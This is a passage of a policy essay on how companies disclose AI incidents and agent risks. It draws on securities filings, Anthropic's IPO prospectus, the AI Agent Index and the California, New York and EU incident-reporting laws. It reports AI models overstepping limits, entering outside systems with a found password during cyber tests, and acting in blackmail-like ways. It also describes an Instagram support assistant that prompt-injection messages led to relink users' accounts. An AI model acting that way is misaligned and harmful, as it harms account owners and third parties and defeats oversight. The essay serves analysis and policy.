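In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) took their list of AI incidents from three public databases, which rely on media coverage. They counted any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, so the list extends well beyond agents, from search rankings to driver assistance. After merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 SEC-reporting companies that had supplied or used a system involved in at least one incident.

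Companies can warn of a kind of harm but cannot predict a particular accident, so the researchers matched incidents to filings by risk type. They used 24 categories, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines many earlier lists of AI risks. A language model assigned these categories to incidents and to passages in the filings' risk factors. Its labels scored 0.92 for agreement with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on a sample of 100 passages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

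For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had already mentioned that type of risk in its latest annual report or any quarterly report since. They then checked its next annual or quarterly report and any 8-K about the incident. Only 1,901 incidents had filings from both before and after the incident, and each fell into one of four groups.

| | Risk type disclosed afterwards | Risk type not disclosed afterwards |
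|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed before the incident** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) |
| **Not disclosed before the incident** | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, show the difference. In November 2024 its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned that its AI might produce "harmful content", and it repeated the warning in its next annual report, so the incident counts as covered. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet mentioned no such risk before or afterwards, so this incident counts as missed.

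Whether a company disclosed the risk type depended heavily on who bore the harm. Companies disclosed it in 67% of cases for system failures, in which software makes errors, breaks down or gets hacked. They did so in only 2% of cases for what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, surveillance, damage to the news media and concentration of power. For discrimination and privacy, the figure was somewhat under half.

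Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to whether the people harmed can make the company pay. A person whose data leaks can complain, sue or leave, but when a country's news sites lose their readers, no particular person has a claim. Fraud fits this explanation too. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved outsiders misusing a platform, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. The victims can rarely recover their money from the platform, because American law largely shields it from liability for what others post. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers observed only what companies disclosed and did not measure what the incidents cost them.

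A company that lists many AI risks will match more incidents by luck. To account for this, in one of several tests of the contrast, they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. With shuffled labels, companies would have warned in advance of 29% of social system harms, compared with the real figure of 1%. For system failures, the shuffled figure was 54% and the real one 62%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why companies so rarely warned of social system harms, but the higher rate for system failures owes much to which companies had the failures and how many risks they listed.

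The gap was 52 percentage points among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, compared with 61 for the whole sample, so a handful of companies did not produce it. Whether the researchers dated incidents from the start of the harm or from their entry in a database also made little difference. The choice of categories matters more. If a mention of any AI harm counts as a match, companies missed only 26% of all incidents and 33% of the social harms. The 2% figure therefore depends on separating harms such as damage to the news media from others such as inaccurate chatbot answers. That distinction is reasonable, because a warning about inaccurate answers does not indicate a risk to the news media.

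The databases omit incidents that never reached the press and over-represent large English-speaking companies. The study also cannot show that anyone broke the law, because a company may legally leave out a risk that is immaterial to its investors.

### Why coverage improved

Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first half of 2026. The improvement was very uneven.

| Kind of harm | Share missed, earlier | Share missed, later |
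|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Much of this progress consists of longer lists of risks. In its annual report of January 2024, Alphabet wrote that its AI work might create risks related to "harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination", intellectual property, defamation, data privacy, cybersecurity "and other issues". That sentence alone counts as disclosing six of the 24 risk types.

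The timing also suggests that companies were reacting to AI in general. The share of companies disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a type of risk. More than a quarter of these fell in the first three months of 2024, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

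To check whether the warnings were relevant, the researchers had two language models read 94 covered incidents beside the matching text. In 89 cases, each model rated the text as describing the harm that occurred, but nearly half of these matches rested on a general statement about the company's AI. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning of Bing Chat's fabrications. Tesla accounted for more than half of the specific matches, because it had told investors that its cars had been in accidents and would be in more, some of them fatal.

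Even after an incident, companies seldom changed the text much. They left the relevant passage unchanged after 45% of the 845 covered incidents, and made edits that added nothing about the risk after 44%. After another 8%, they said more about the risk in general. They named the technology, product or harm involved after 2.7%, and reported the incident itself after 1.2%. Of all 1,901 incidents, the companies involved reported 33, or 1.7%. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) that found a similar rate, 1.3%.

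For AI agents, the 1.7% matters more than the 50%. When an agent pays a forged invoice or obeys an attacker's email, that is a system failure, the kind of harm companies now mention most reliably. Readers of the risk factors will therefore usually learn that agents can go wrong, but will rarely learn about actual incidents.

Companies had warned of the type of risk involved in 58% of incidents with systems they supplied to others, but in only 24% of incidents with systems they only used. The company deploying an AI agent often decides which accounts it can access, so the company that knows most about the agent's permissions may be less likely than the supplier to warn of the risk.

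### Meta's warning about agents

In its annual report of January 29, 2026, Meta warned investors that its work on AI exposed it to "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Prompt injection means feeding an AI system text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

Meta was then using an AI assistant to handle customer support and account recovery on Instagram. Hackers began exploiting it on April 17, according to the incident records that Allmendinger and colleagues used. They used simple text messages to get the assistant to link other people's accounts to new email addresses that the hackers supplied, which let them reset the passwords. They took over the former Obama White House account, the accounts of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force, and accounts of ordinary users. Some of the accounts were offered for sale.

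Thirteen days later, Meta filed its quarterly report, changing its January warning that new AI features "may introduce" vulnerabilities to say that they "have introduced" them. Meta also added AI agents to its warning that employees, contractors and vendors could defeat its security through their errors or be tricked by outsiders. It extended the warning to people who use AI agents as well. But as Allmendinger and colleagues note, Meta did not acknowledge that the risk had materialized.

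Meta may not have understood the attack by April 30, and the theft of some accounts could well be immaterial to a company of its size. The new wording is a slight improvement because it describes the vulnerabilities in the past tense. But Instagram users needed to know that the assistant could change an account's email address, and whether a person checked each change. Neither version of the warning includes this information, and securities law gave Meta little reason to add it.

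### What companies announce about AI

An 8-K would be the natural place to report a serious AI incident soon after it happened. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned financial results or agreements, such as model licences and contracts for computing power, and safety rarely came up. They used a language model to classify the tone of the filings with enough text, and it rated 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral.

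Companies file 8-Ks for events such as signing a large contract, so good news in them is not a sign of concealment. The count does show, however, that voluntary reporting of AI problems has not filled the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. Of the 9,974 passages they found mentioning AI in companies' notices of current events, only 231 disclosed an AI risk type.

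The largest developers filed few such notices. In nearly three years, Amazon filed 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11 and Microsoft 10. Strauss and colleagues therefore conclude that an annual disclosure duty would make these companies more transparent than a notice requirement would.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The companies that file annual reports mostly sell something besides agents, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before its initial public offering, better shows how a specialist developer decides what is material to investors. The risk factors make up about 30% of the 240,000-word document, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), and fill about 94 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

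That is about seven times the average for large companies' annual reports in 2024, but companies selling shares for the first time have more to explain. Nobody seems to have published comparable word counts for earlier offerings, so it is hard to tell how unusual the length is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of initial public offerings, mainly because the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

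Most of what Anthropic wrote about agents describes what could happen. Increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" and work too fast for human reviewers to monitor. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so if they misbehave inside the company, they could introduce vulnerabilities into later models. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that harm done by agents acting for users could bring large claims, and that it is uncertain who would be liable or how far contracts would protect the company. Anthropic also doubted that even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident.

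Other passages describe incidents that had already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more login details, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques.

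The account of the break-ins is far more informative than Meta's warning. No rival could copy it, and the organizations whose systems the model entered could check it. It also shows what one model accessed, which is the most useful fact about permissions. But Mills reports no figures on how often Anthropic's agents exceed their limits in ordinary use or how much access customers usually give them. Even the best passages would give little help to a deployer choosing a spending limit.

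Anthropic probably included the break-ins more because they could hurt its reputation than because of their direct cost, since customers choose it partly for its emphasis on safety. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $17.0 billion, so an incident that cost $10 million would have equaled less than 0.1% of it. Anthropic also had a legal motive, because buyers of shares can sue if a prospectus omits required facts. It had already published its own accounts of these break-ins between July and September, so including them revealed little new information.

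Some of these motives weaken after the offering. An investor who later sues over pure silence in an annual report has a much weaker case. And if the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal, Anthropic could omit risk factors from its periodic reports until late 2031. One good prospectus is therefore weak evidence that investors will keep receiving this kind of information. Rijo reports, however, that Anthropic added new material on AI safety in an amended filing a week later.

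### Who the prospectus is for

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the risks to everyone else. It presents catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as possible expenses for the company. Anthropic also lists its public statements about AI's dangers as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would describe, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

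Anthropic is an unusually good candidate for such a request. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware also requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort rather than results.

Chakravorti's examples of missing harms are less persuasive. They are a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. None seems to involve Anthropic's products, and a company can hardly report on other organizations' victims. The examples come from a register of AI harms that Chakravorti runs with Oxfam, so he also has an interest in the comparison. The proposal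 would be stronger if it covered only harms that Anthropic's systems had caused and its records could confirm.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down the danger, though others found the filing extreme. He says it mentioned extinction only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI as an ordinary technical matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. If that estimate is anywhere near right, the investor's test is a strange tool for the subject, because the most that shareholders could lose as investors is their shares, even if AI killed everyone.

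### Agent washing

Companies can also mislead investors through "agent washing", which means selling ordinary software as an AI agent or claiming that an agent needs less human help than it does. It is a form of AI washing, the SEC's term for exaggerated claims about AI. The research firm Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling "agentic" products had real ones.

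Two cases from 2025 concerned how much human labor AI products relied on. In January the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. In April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

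Existing law handles exaggerated claims about AI fairly well, because an exaggeration is a false statement and the rules against fraud also cover private companies. Strauss and colleagues report that shareholders brought 7 class actions over misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025. They want the SEC to keep bringing its own cases.

But these lawsuits may also make companies say less. A developer that publishes a precise figure for its agent's autonomy gives shareholders a statement to check, much as SolarWinds did when it described its password rules. Developers also have reason to describe autonomy differently to investors and customers. Investors may reward a company whose agent works alone, while a cautious customer wants to hear that a person approves each payment. A common definition of autonomy would make it harder to describe the same agent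 in both ways.

### Is securities law the right vehicle?

The SEC has so far declined to write disclosure rules specifically for AI and relies on materiality, as Atkins explained in December 2025. The argument for this approach is that general rules can cover new technology without being rewritten. The share of companies disclosing AI harms rose from 13% to 57% in under four years without an AI-specific rule, whereas a detailed questionnaire written in 2022 would have barely covered agents. But companies mostly added general warnings and seldom reported their own incidents, so investors had little basis for telling one company from another.

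Atkins was addressing the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency on investors' interests. That month the committee recommended three modest additions to company disclosures. Companies would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence" and disclose how their boards oversee it, if they do. Where the effects are material, they would also describe how they use AI and how it affects their operations and customers. The definition is the best of the three, since investors cannot compare companies' claims about AI if each uses the term differently, and a stated definition would make agent washing easier to prove. The board disclosure is less promising, because companies already make a similar one about cybersecurity, and those with past attacks say much the same as those without. None of the three would require a company to report an incident.

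Strauss and colleagues would go further. They want the SEC to first issue guidance on which AI events count as material, as its staff did for cyber risk in 2011. Companies would then report material AI incidents under a new item on Form 8-K and describe their AI use, oversight, controls and dependence on outside suppliers in a new section of the annual report. Machine-readable labels would help analysts compare these disclosures. Companies would decide when to file by monitoring internal warning signs, such as a jump in harmful outputs or in successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

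A new 8-K item would rely on forms and a legal test that companies already know. It would also give them an obvious place to report bad news, which they now tend to put under the voluntary Item 8.01, if they report it at all. Strauss and colleagues support the idea by saying the cyber rule "seems to have worked", but the evidence on that rule is much more mixed. A more serious obstacle is the size of some companies. Amazon had warned of the type of risk involved in only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident at such a large company may be too small to matter to a reasonable investor, and a new form would not change that. The internal warning signs that companies would use to decide whether to file would reveal more than most of the filings, but companies would not have to publish them.

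Allmendinger and colleagues favour double materiality, which would also count serious harm to outsiders. Their best evidence is the 2% figure for social system harms, but their finding on AI safety and failures is more relevant to agents. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 383 of these incidents, but for 245 of them the warnings named only the company as a victim. Such warnings cover the developer's legal bills but omit losses to outsiders, such as the timber merchant who never gets paid.

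Europe's experience suggests that a broader materiality test alone would not be enough. Allmendinger and colleagues report that the European sustainability standards cover ten topics, none of them specifically about AI. They also cite research finding that, in the first two years of reporting, companies were less likely to treat harm to outside communities as material than harm to workers or customers. Managers who can decide for themselves which impacts are serious still seem to give more weight to the people closest to the business.

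Regulators could instead make harm to outsiders expensive enough to matter to investors. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine online services up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of revenue for prohibited practices. A credible threat of a fine that large is material at any company. But a regulator has to know about harm before it can fine a company for it, so this approach needs a source of incident reports.

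All of these proposals are limited to companies that report to the SEC, and only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents involved one. The databases named no company in some of the other incidents, but many involved private companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any SEC-reporting company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X came next among companies outside the reporting system. Anthropic's share offering brings it into that system, while OpenAI remains outside.

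Strauss and colleagues would bring such companies in by changing the rules on private fundraising. They would count the people behind each pooled investment fund as separate shareholders and require a company to register once it had raised, for example, $1 billion or reached 250 shareholders. This would cover the largest developers but miss a small company with a widely used agent, because the test is how much money a company has raised, not what its agents can do.

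A separate safety law could apply to every developer above some level of use or capability, whoever owns it. It could also require disclosures written for deployers or regulators, so it would not have to adapt a test designed for shareholders. Its main disadvantage is that it would lose investors as an audience. Mine safety records had been public for years, but injuries fell only after the same records appeared where investors would see them. A new law would also lack fifty years of court rulings on what its terms mean.

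The mine rule also shows that a legislature can use both. Because the records came from federal inspectors, managers did not have to decide whether each violation was material, and investors did not have to rely on the company's account of what happened.

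## What do agent developers disclose now, and what does AI law already require?

Developers of AI agents publish a good deal outside securities filings: help pages, security certificates, usage policies and, for some products, a *system card*. A system card describes an AI system's abilities, the tests its developer ran and the risks those tests revealed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the fullest survey of this material and records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by December 31, 2025.

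The researchers used language models to find 95 candidate agents and then screened them. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle vague requests. It also had to matter commercially or publicly, for example by having a developer worth at least $1 billion or drawing 10,000 web searches. The researchers left out agents that only a company's own staff could use, that took programming skill to set up, or that served a single field such as legal analysis. Of the final 30, 12 were chat assistants with tools, 5 worked inside a web browser, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

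Seven researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, from the name of the legal entity behind it to how a user can stop it. Each researcher answered the same set of questions for every agent, which kept the standard the same for every developer, and a second person reviewed each answer. The researchers then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% replied, but with substantive comments on only four agents.

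The researchers ran no tests of their own. A blank entry means they found nothing public, and the developer may still have extensive unpublished test results.

### Five levels of autonomy

The Index describes autonomy on a five-level scale that Feng and other researchers devised earlier. The levels depend on how much the user still has to do. The examples apply the scale to the building firm's payment agent.

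| Level | User's role | What this could mean for paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner decides on each payment and the agent fills in the form |
| 2 | Collaborator | The owner and the agent plan the work together and share it out |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks the owner for information or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except for risky payments, which the owner must approve |
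| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything and the owner can only watch or stop it |

A single agent can operate at several levels. If the building firm's agent pays anything under $10,000 on its own but asks before paying larger sums, it works at level 5 for small invoices and level 4 for large ones. Staufer and colleagues put Perplexity's ordinary search assistant at level 2 and its Deep Research mode at level 5. They put OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 because it asks the user to approve sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout.

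Browser agents generally work at levels 4 and 5. Two of the five, including Perplexity's Comet, give the user little chance to intervene between the first instruction and the end of the task.

On business platforms, an agent operates at autonomy level 1 or 2 while people design it step by step, and at levels 3 to 5 once it is finished. A new email or a changed database record can trigger the finished agent with nobody present. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires human approval of actions by default, but a customer can let Breeze agents run in the background without approval. Because customers choose the level of autonomy, HubSpot cannot state a single level for Breeze.

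### What developers publish about safety

Eight of the 45 questions were about safety. They covered guardrails, *sandboxing* (running an agent in a sealed-off environment), the risks the developer had evaluated, the results of its safety tests, testing by outsiders, performance benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, that made 240 entries.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
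|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Safety accounts for less than a fifth of the questions but more than half of these gaps. Only about 8% of the entries on other subjects were blank.

The 56% figure slightly overstates how much developers withhold, because a blank under "known incidents" may only mean that nobody has reported one. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or security concerns for eight agents, which leaves at most 22 blanks in that field. Excluding that field, at least 113 of the remaining 210 entries are blank.

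The *Further Details* page on the AI Agent Index website counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy". Developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count is slightly uncertain, because one of the paper's case studies lists only two systems with a dedicated card. Across all 30 agents in the index, the researchers found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23.

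The agents that run with the least supervision are in the two groups with the most missing information. This may reflect who develops them, so it does not show that developers hide more as autonomy rises. Many of the chat assistants belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already write system cards for their models, while most business platforms belong to software companies that don't usually write them. Disclosure varied widely between developers. Claude Code had public information on all eight safety questions, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it on one.

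Business platforms tend to offer certificates instead. Most developers in the Index cite general security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern how a company protects data. HubSpot says that Breeze underwent penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in, but doesn't give the method or the results. Much like the annual cybersecurity section that listed companies have filed since 2024, this discloses that a process exists but not how the product performed.

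Information about how users can control agents is patchy. Developers of 20 agents documented a way to pause or stop them. For four others that run on their own, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, the researchers found no documented way to do so. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once. For 12 agents, users could not monitor usage or were notified only when they hit a limit.

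People who deal with someone else's agent get the least information. Developers of 21 agents documented no default practice of telling people they are dealing with an AI system. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically so websites can verify where they came from. If the timber merchant in the earlier example takes orders online, it usually couldn't tell whether the building firm's owner or an agent had placed an order.

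Several of the products in the Index have since changed or have successors. The Index is still a useful baseline for what developers did without an American law on the most advanced AI models, because its cutoff fell one day before the first such law took effect. It can't show a trend, because the 2024 edition used different criteria and only nine of its questions carried over unchanged. Repeating the 2025 questions on the same kinds of agents would be an easy way to find out whether the new laws changed anything.

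### Why a model's system card says little about an agent

Most of the 30 agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The agent's developer adds instructions, memory and tools to the model, and the deployer adds accounts and data. A system card for the model doesn't cover what either of them adds.

Suppose two firms read the same card, which reports that the model obeyed malicious instructions hidden in an email in 1% of tests. One firm lets its agent draft replies that a person reads before sending, so a successful attack produces an odd draft. The other, the building firm, lets the same model pay invoices of up to $10,000. If fraudsters send it 200 such emails in a year, and each independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Each success can cost the firm up to $10,000.

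The 1% figure may not hold for either firm. The agent's developer may have added a filter that catches most hidden instructions, which would make the agent safer than the bare model. It may also have added a memory that carries an instruction from one email into next week's work, which the model's test did not cover. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers risk "false assurance" if they rely only on documents about the model.

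Who can test the whole agent depends on how the product is built. OpenAI controls the model and the software around it in ChatGPT Agent, so it can test them together. HubSpot relies on OpenAI's models and lets its customers design the agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use those agents, and the customers cannot inspect the model. OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer could each publish an accurate document about their own part even if no one had tested the finished agent.

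Model cards cannot replace a description of the agent, but they are still useful because so many agents are built on so few models. A weakness in one model can appear in dozens of products, and outside testers can cover much of the market by concentrating on a handful of models.

### What California and New York require

American states have written their AI disclosure laws around models. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers *frontier developers*, which train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Every frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report stating the model's intended uses, the restrictions on those uses, and basic facts such as the languages the model handles.

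Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in their transparency reports and publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must cover topics including independent assessments, internal governance, protection of unreleased models against theft, and responses to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year.

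Other information goes only to the state. California's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few specified things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or theft "with no meaningful human oversight". A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Because the law counts harm to the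 public and expressly excludes harm to investors, its test is a form of impact materiality, with an extremely high threshold.

Four kinds of event are critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model, and death or injury from loss of control over a model. The fourth requires no harm and is the only one that resembles a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

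A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes short reports that give the date and nature of the incident and state whether it involved the use of a frontier model. A developer could complete such a report without mentioning which accounts an agent could reach or whether anyone was supervising it.

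New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter but moved closer to California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the duties begin on January 1, 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that imminent danger shortens the deadline to 24 hours, as in California, and that the state's Department of Financial Services may share reports with other public bodies, including the attorney general.

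The amendment also changed the test for who counts as a large developer from computing power to revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this narrows the group with the fuller duties. Revenue is easy to verify, but a well-funded laboratory that has trained a powerful model and sold little so far avoids those duties, even though its model may be as dangerous as a rival's.

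According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois is the third state with a law of this kind, also based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has two separate incident-reporting duties. One applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

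A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Developers who sign also send the AI Office a detailed report on each model and publish a summary if that is needed to reduce the risks. Under the code, they should consider a model's access to tools and the degree of human oversight when they assess its risks. This addresses agents more directly than the American laws do, but most of the information goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

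The second duty, in Article 73, applies to *high-risk* AI systems, those sold for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running power grids. The developer must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of learning of it. A company that uses the system must also inform the developer and the authorities when it notices a serious incident.

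Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. One serious injury is therefore enough, while the injury threshold in California's definition of catastrophe is more than 50 people. Article 73's main limit is its list of uses. It would cover an agent that rejects job applicants, but probably not the building firm's payment agent, because paying suppliers isn't listed. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, in many cases until December 2027.

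The table compares the two state laws with the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which cover many of the same companies.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same since the amendment | Developers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ calculations |
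| Public | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk |
| Authorities only | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Incident reports and full model reports |
| Incident | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe, plus some deception by a model | Much the same | Serious harm to people, property, rights, the environment or infrastructure |
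| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

The penalties for a large developer differ greatly between California and the EU. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in California's maximum fine of $1 million about every eight minutes, and a single fine would matter mainly for the embarrassment. At that rate its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the EU's 3% penalty would be about $2 billion.

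California can also fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. This makes the framework enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, as the SolarWinds case did in securities law. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a commitment to test every agent against 500 kinds of attack.

### What these laws leave out

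According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that frontier model developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. This approach works less well for agents because the company that trains the model is often not the company that builds the agent.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply 10 of the 30 agents in the Index, and Chinese developers with their own models supply 5. The other 15 come from companies such as Perplexity, Salesforce, HubSpot and Zapier, which mostly rely on models from those three American companies. A company that only builds an agent around someone else's model does not count as a frontier developer under California or New York law, however many customers it has. The model's supplier has to publish a report, but it may not know which tools the agent has or how often the agent goes wrong.

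Disclosure laws also mostly leave out deployers. Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate them as a separate class, and SB 53 also places its disclosure duties on developers. Article 73 of the EU AI Act is the exception, but only for high-risk uses. Yet the deployer often decides how much the agent may spend and which mailbox it may read. Securities filings had a similar gap, with companies much less likely to have warned of a risk when they only used the AI system involved.

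Ordinary failures fall far below the American thresholds. The agent in the earlier example emptied the savings accounts of 400 families, who lost $20 million. At $50,000 a family, it would have to empty more than 20,000 accounts in a single incident to pass California's $1 billion threshold. The "single incident" requirement matters as much as the amount, because agents tend to repeat their mistakes. If an agent wrongly pays out $9,000 at each of 200,000 small firms over a year, the losses total $1.8 billion, but a developer could argue that these are 200,000 small incidents.

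A high threshold makes sense because the legislature was trying to prevent catastrophes, and California's disaster agency would learn little from many reports of garbled payments. But such a law doesn't help a deployer decide whether to trust an agent with its bank account, and it requires reports of few of the minor events that might warn of a major one.

None of the published documents has to describe an agent's permissions. A Californian transparency report covers a model's intended uses and restrictions, so a developer might mention that the model can operate a browser. It does not have to state what a particular agent can reach by default, which actions need approval, or whether the customer can switch that approval off. The definition of catastrophic risk addresses autonomy in the phrase "no meaningful human oversight", but only as a condition for counting certain disasters. If a tired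 employee clicked "approve" on each of the transfers, the developer could argue that there was human oversight and that the thefts fell outside that part of the definition.

### How the duties have worked so far

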